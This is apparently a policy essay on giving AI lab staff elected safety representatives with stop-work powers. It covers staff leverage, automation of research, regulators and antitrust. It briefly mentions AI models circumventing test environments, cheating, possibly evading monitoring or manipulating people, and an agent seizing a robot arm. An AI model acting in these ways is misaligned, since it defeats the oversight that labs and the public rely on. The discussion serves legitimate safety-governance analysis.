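One common view is that lab staff are too comfortable to organise. The forum post *Unions for AI safety* suggests that well-paid AI workers may lack the class consciousness to form a union, though they could easily afford to fund one. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour. Gizmodo's *It Seems Like a Great Time for Meta and Amazon Devs* puts more of the blame on employers, which it says are extremely aggressive in detecting and breaking up union drives. Both explanations can be true, since employers need less intimidation to keep comfortable staff out of a union.

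Others think researchers' scarcity gives them power as well as wealth. In Brookings' *Researchers united*, a venture capitalist argues that skilled staff in AI labs may have more power than the chief executives. The best-known evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

The staff's revolt was an impressive use of leverage, but it did not obviously serve safety. The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it, and the revolt defeated the only body with the authority to remove him. Employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

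Curi gives more recent examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give a further $25 million to a political group that promotes AI after some researchers criticised the group. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The employees may be claiming too much credit, since OpenAI attributes its positions to how quickly its technology is advancing, and executives also had to respond to a political backlash.

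Tan doubts that a strike would work in most of the industry. The technology staff of the New York Times struck around the 2024 presidential election, when the paper needed its website most. They had strong support, but nothing major broke. Tan argues in Blanc's interview that much technology work goes into future products, so stopping it does not hurt present profits. This is persuasive for a wage dispute. But a group that wants to delay a dangerous model would be withholding the work needed to build it, and losing a month of research might hurt a lab in a close race more than losing a month of sales.

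Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that technology workers as a whole have lost bargaining power, especially because of AI, whereas Curi describes a small elite that still has it. Under a 1938 Supreme Court decision, American employers can permanently replace workers who strike over pay or similar demands. A lab could replace striking raters within weeks but might never find substitutes for its best researchers. Scarcity therefore protects some employees much better than others. In 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

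### When AI agents do the research

AI researchers are also helping to automate their own work, which could make their skills less scarce. Lovely argued in May 2026 that their power was near its peak, because a lab that fully automated AI research could replace its most expensive workers with chips. Some people thought this might happen that year, but he expected it to take longer. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn they wanted a union now for a similar reason.

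In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They reported using its model Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Both shares are self-reported, and they are almost certainly higher now because models have improved greatly since. They also measure how often staff used AI, not how much of the research would continue without the staff.

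That difference affects workers' leverage. Suppose a project has ten steps and AI agents can do nine of them quickly. The people who do the tenth can still stop the project by walking out, and each day of a walkout delays more work than before because the other nine steps move faster. Once agents can do the tenth step too, a walkout no longer stops the project. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum debate expected workers' value to decline gradually. This may be true of the workforce as a whole, but the few people who remain essential could lose their value suddenly.

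Automation would also leave fewer people in a position to notice safety problems. A researcher who reads transcripts may notice that a model is cheating, as a refinery inspector may notice that a pipe has worn thin. If agents run the experiments and summarise the results, a supervisor might see only the summary. An agent could report a fault, but it cannot make a protected disclosure, vote for a safety representative or resign, and the lab can retrain it or switch it off. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) argues that AIs would find it harder than human employees to gain leverage, even if they became just as important to the company.

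Agents have one advantage as a source of evidence, because they can leave a complete log of what they did. Most of the doubts at Richmond and on the Deepwater Horizon came to light only when investigators interviewed the survivors. Someone independent of management would need the right to read the agents' logs, the time to read them and enough experience of the work to recognise a problem. As labs automate, fewer of their employees will have that experience.

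## What a statutory safety representative in an AI lab could do

No country appears to have given AI lab staff elected safety representatives with powers over the models they build, and hardly anyone has published a proposal for such a role. Most ideas for giving lab employees more influence concern individual employees or the company's board. Applying the British and Norwegian rules to a hypothetical lab gives a better idea of what safety representatives could do.

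### Existing proposals

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest to proposing stop-work authority for AI. It considers what should happen if the US government merged all frontier AI development into one project under its control. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. The order would go through one senior employee, who would have to carry it out and would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have the final say. The technical team would have to present a safety case to the board before training resumed.

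Under this plan, the person who calls the halt is not elected and gains no right to read other teams' test results. Hastings-Woodhouse does propose something like a representative for less urgent disagreements. An employee could send a surrogate to argue their case anonymously before a panel, and could appeal against its decision. The proposal is based on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review technical objections.

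Other proposals would give staff more influence over the whole company. Ferreras (2025) argues in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* that protecting whistleblowers is not enough, because people inside a lab know about its technology much sooner than regulators do. Ferreras proposes giving workers their own chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and the workers' chamber could veto major strategic decisions. This chamber would be far more powerful than a safety representative, but it might not use its power for safety. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him, and a workers' chamber would probably have done the same.

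The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests that worker-run committees at OpenAI and Anthropic could have more say over decisions that managers usually make. It also warns that employees may lack the information they need, and may not act in the public interest when a small elite has a lot of money at stake. A right to read the safety case would help with the first problem but not the second.

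*What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes that employees promise to resign together if their company crosses certain red lines. This agreement needs no new law. A third party could keep the signatories' names secret, tell the employer how many had signed, and perhaps decide whether the company had crossed a line. The post predicts that a company would look for loopholes in the wording. Any rule that depends on written commitments has this weakness, including the one discussed below.

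### An illustration: a lab with 1,000 staff

The lab, dispute and cost figures in this example are invented. The lab has 1,000 employees, and a new law applies the rules for British offshore platforms to it. Those rules limit a constituency to 40 members, so the staff elect at least 25 representatives. If 25 representatives each spend one day a week on the role, it takes up the working time of five full-time employees, or half a percent of the workforce.

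The boundaries of the constituencies can decide which teams get a representative. Suppose 80 of the staff test models for dangerous abilities. If they form two constituencies of 40, they choose two representatives. If management spreads them evenly across all 25 constituencies, each has about three of them, and their colleagues can outvote them in every one. The law would therefore need to guarantee seats for the teams that work most closely with the models.

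The representatives could read the lab's safety case and its evaluation results. No lab has yet written a full safety case for a training run, but OpenAI has published early guidelines on what one should contain. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

The dispute begins when the lab pauses a reinforcement learning run because the model has found a way around part of its test environment. In its published safety framework, the lab promises that after such a pause it will not resume training until it has tested whether the model tries to evade monitoring. Managers schedule the restart for Monday, but the test needs three more days, so they decide to carry it out while the run continues. On Friday two representatives, an evaluator and an infrastructure engineer, look for the test result, find none, and object in writing.

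Without a right to see the records, the engineer might not have known that the test was missing. The evaluator would have known but might not have wanted to challenge the restart alone.

### Why immediate danger is a poor test

Under Norway's test, the two representatives would have to claim that employees' life or health was in immediate danger, which they could not honestly do. Restarting the run puts the lab's employees in no more danger than anyone else, and any harm from the model might come weeks later. Managers could also say that their monitoring system would catch any problem, much as Equinor relied on milder measures in the helicopter dispute.

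A few AI incidents might meet the Norwegian test. If an AI agent took control of a robot arm in a laboratory where people were working, a representative could order everyone to stop. But most serious dangers at a frontier lab are of a different kind.

Extending the test to cover the public would help only partly, because the danger would still have to be immediate. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, for example, would create a state AI Safety Commission that could issue emergency orders. Until the commission wrote its own definition of catastrophic harm, a missing test result would not be enough for an order, because the commission would need substantial evidence that an AI system had directly caused, or was imminently likely to cause, harm such as ten deaths or a long failure of essential services.

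### A breach of the lab's own commitments

A better trigger for this dispute would be a breach of the lab's written safety commitments. The representatives would have to show that the lab had promised a test before restarting and was about to restart without finishing it. They would not have to predict what the model might do.

This also makes the problem easier to recognise, because noticing that a document doesn't exist takes much less judgement than interpreting an alarm. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, a mechanism for stopping something is useless if nobody detects the condition that should trigger it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, a release of toxic gas killed four workers in 2014. The control room had received several alarms, but staff did not interpret them properly.

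The trigger works less well when a lab's promise is vague. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that xAI was the only frontier company whose safety framework named the tests it would use to track dangerous abilities, and even xAI had not decided which scores would require action. Representatives could show that a lab had skipped a named test, but they would struggle to show that it had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

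A more serious objection is that labs would respond by promising less, as Bullock and Arnold feared they would if whistleblower protection depended on company policies. The incentive would be stronger here, because a halt harms the company more than a report does. Anthropic has already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, even without such a law.

Legislators could limit this by setting a minimum list of tests that every lab must commit to in its framework, and by barring labs from weakening a commitment for a run that has already begun. Neither measure would help if a lab did something very dangerous that its framework didn't mention. For those cases, representatives would need a separate right to report to a regulator what federal whistleblower law calls a "substantial and specific danger".

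### Who decides, and how fast

The quickest way to end the dispute is for the managers to finish the test before restarting. The dispute is harder to settle if they argue that the framework doesn't require the test, perhaps because the incident was too minor to count. Someone else then has to decide, because the managers have already approved the restart.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers who could check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. The candidates include large accounting firms, law firms, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, working alone or together. These reviewers would not judge whether the framework was good enough. In the most thorough version, they would assess the lab every 12 months, and the lab would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

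An annual review would come too late for a restart on Monday, but the lab could keep a reviewer on call. The reviewer would only have to decide whether a particular sentence required a particular test before this restart. An experienced lawyer and an evaluator could probably do that in three days, the same time the missing test would take.

The law would also have to settle whether the run stays paused in the meantime. In Norway a halt lasts until the regulator decides. A halt that instead expired after a fixed time would protect the lab from a slow reviewer, but it would also give the lab a reason to withhold documents until time ran out. The Norwegian rule seems better, as long as the reviewer has a firm deadline.

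Emergencies need a much faster procedure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and they then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. No election or outside review could be completed that quickly. Representatives are better suited to decisions that managers make over several days, such as when to restart training.

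### The cost of a day's delay

There is no reliable public figure for what an idle day costs a frontier lab, but it can be roughly estimated. If the run uses 100,000 chips and an hour on each chip is worth $2, a day's halt would waste $4.8 million of computing, and a three-day halt $14.4 million. A week's halt, roughly as long as the Norwegian helicopter decision took, would waste $33.6 million.

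Labs already accept similarly large costs for safety. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On a 60-day run of the size in this example, that would be $57.6 million, four times the cost of the three-day halt.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A lab can resume from a saved copy of the model and use the idle chips for other work, such as safety research or serving customers, so it might lose much less than $4.8 million a day. But a delay might make it miss a launch date or lose its lead over a competitor, either of which could be worth far more than the computing.

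The training time lost to halts also affects how often representatives should be able to use the power. If they halted one run for three days every three months, the lab would lose about 3% of its training time. If all 25 could halt runs separately and repeatedly over the same complaint, the loss could be much greater. The law could limit this loss by requiring two representatives to agree, as the British rules do for reports of imminent danger, and by allowing only one halt per alleged breach.

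### Which regulator could rule

No existing regulator seems able to rule on the missing test within three days.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest powers over frontier models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its provider and order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers could put heavy pressure on a lab, but they mainly cover models already on the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a lab would probably argue that this exclusion covers a paused training run. The Act also gives companies that build products on a model a formal right to complain about its provider. The provider's own staff have no equivalent right and can use only the AI Office's reporting tool.

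California's SB 53 is closer to what the representatives need, because it prohibits large developers from breaking their own published frameworks. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the example, about five hours of idle computing costs that much, so a lab that considered only money would pay the penalty and restart the run. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to order the lab to keep the run paused.

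There may also be a dispute about which promises count. OpenAI (2026) noted in its framework for legal compliance, published in May, that its separate Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt development, includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A court might therefore decide that the company had broken a promise the law doesn't enforce. A statute on safety representatives would need to cover every safety commitment a lab publishes, regardless of which document contains it.

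American workplace inspectors cannot order a halt either. *The Law of Stop* explains that an inspector who finds an imminent danger can only tell the employer and employees and recommend that the Labor Department go to court.

British inspectors have more power. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, an HSE inspector can issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious personal injury. The danger does not need to be immediate, and the Act covers risks to the public as well as to staff. On paper, HSE may therefore have the best existing power to halt a training run in Britain. But it would have to persuade a tribunal that training a model creates such a risk, and its inspectors know far more about industrial hazards such as gas leaks than about reinforcement learning.

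The relevant technical knowledge is at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments set up both to study and test models with the labs' cooperation, not to regulate the labs. Britain could combine the institute's expertise with the legal power of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The institute would advise on the missing test, and an HSE inspector would issue any notice. An American version would need new legislation to give someone the power to rule on such disputes.

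Either way, the regulator would need to know a lot about the lab before a dispute began, as Havtil did about the helicopters. A regulator that first heard about a training run on the day it was halted would struggle to reach a decision within days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because the framework did not specify what the company would share.

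### A tripartite forum and antitrust law

Representatives at a single lab could not settle wider questions, such as which tests every lab should promise in its framework. A body like Norway's Safety Forum could discuss them, but someone would first have to decide who would represent staff.

No frontier lab recognises a union for its own staff, so no union could claim to speak for the workforce. The Communication Workers Union has members at Google DeepMind, but it could hardly speak for researchers at Anthropic. A participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* proposed Machine Learning Workers for Responsible AI, an association spanning companies and countries. It could start with a minority of staff and without winning a union election, but employers could reasonably ask whom it represented. If each lab had elected safety representatives, they could choose delegates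 to the forum, which is a good reason to create the representatives first.

Existing AI bodies do not fill this gap. The Frontier Model Forum's members are companies. The AI Act's advisory forum has places for industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia. A union might qualify as civil society, but the Act reserves no seat for lab employees.

The nearest thing to a tripartite meeting was a one-day, invitation-only conference at the Palace of Westminster, which the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a labour centre at Harvard Law School organised for 20 November 2026. The programme, Democratic Intelligence's *AI*, offered 100 places to policymakers, lab staff, unions and scholars. Its speakers included John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union and Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz. The day was due to end with a public pledge, but a conference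 has no authority over anyone once it ends.

A forum would also have to comply with antitrust law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Even if the claim fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of any meeting where rivals discuss the pace of development.

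Involving unions would not remove the antitrust risk. American antitrust law largely exempts unions that act alone in their members' interests, but the exemption does not cover a union that joins employers in restricting a market. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against an electricians' union that had combined with manufacturers and contractors to keep outside equipment out of New York City. A union that agreed with several labs to delay their next models might face a similar case.

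The forum would carry much less antitrust risk if it only advised. American law generally allows competitors to ask the government jointly for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. The labs could therefore tell a regulator which tests they thought necessary, and the regulator could decide whether to require them. Norway's forums already work roughly this way, since neither can issue regulations. A halt at one lab also carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause because it involves no agreement between competitors, but representatives would lose that advantage if they coordinated halts at several labs.

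Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers a citizens' assembly that is independent of labs and governments. Such an assembly would have a better claim than lab employees to speak for the people who bear most of the risk. But its members would know little about a particular training run, so it seems better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to noticing a missing test. A forum could include some assembly members alongside the staff delegates.

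### Leaks of secrets

Labs would worry about giving 25 more people access to their evaluation results. Some results would help a competitor, and a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous. Outside reviewers pose a similar risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

But representatives are employees whom the lab has already vetted, and they don't all need to see everything. The lab could keep sensitive documents in a reading room, record who opens each file, and clear only two or three representatives to read the most dangerous results. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for models a lab uses internally. Cleared staff and relevant government agencies would receive information about the models' abilities,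 evaluations and safety measures.

The law should also list the people with whom representatives may discuss what they read, such as the regulator and the on-call reviewer. After the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR, representatives should not have to guess whom they may talk to.

### Use in political disputes

Google DeepMind's staff want to stop military use of the company's AI. If they had representatives who could halt a training run, managers might suspect that any halt was really a protest against work for the Pentagon. Hastings-Woodhouse raises a related worry, that someone might sabotage a project by faking a safety concern.

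Tying halts to written commitments limits this kind of misuse. Representatives who disliked a military contract could halt a run only if the lab had also broken a safety promise. They might then enforce that promise more eagerly than usual, but the lab could end the halt by keeping the promise. Norway and Queensland also allow halts only for safety reasons, and the records from Queensland's coal mines gave little reason to fear misuse.

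For individual halts, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring senior approval after an hour, or letting staff only request a halt, which an internal team must review quickly. Requests would make sabotage harder, but managers could refuse them, which is the problem stop-work authority is meant to solve.

### Capture by management

Management could also gain too much influence over the representatives. British oil platforms had "tame" representatives, and a lab can offer more than an oil company can, including promotions and equity. Representatives who own shares would lose money if a halt delayed a valuable product.

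Secret ballots and protection from dismissal would help, but they would not remove the financial interest. One remedy is to add a few full-time representatives whom the lab does not employ, as Queensland does. They could advise the elected representatives and take over disputes that an employee was afraid to pursue. Someone independent of the lab would have to pay them. A levy on all frontier labs might be the simplest way to fund them until unions had enough members to do so.

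Even a partly captured representative might be harder to remove than an internal safety team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Either way, a company can reorganise such a team whenever it likes, but it could not abolish a role that the law required.

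### Delay that helps rivals

A halt at one lab might let a less careful competitor get ahead. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum debate warned that an organised workforce could slow its own company and make a company without a union more likely to develop the most powerful AI first. The fear is reasonable, because Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI's pause in August 2026.

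*Unions for AI safety* suggests organising workers at several labs so that they could slow down together, but that would raise the antitrust problem again. A law covering every large lab would be safer. Each lab would then face the same risk of a halt, and that risk would be very small for a lab that kept its promises.

A three-day halt is also much shorter than the two-week pause OpenAI chose for itself. If three days would erase a lab's lead over a rival, the lab is probably under strong pressure to skip other tests too.

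The law would still cover only labs within its territory, not rivals in countries without such a law. A company might also move its most sensitive training runs to an office abroad that has no representatives. Legislators could reduce that risk by applying the rules to any training directed by staff in the country, even if the chips are elsewhere. This would be less effective against a company that moved the staff as well.
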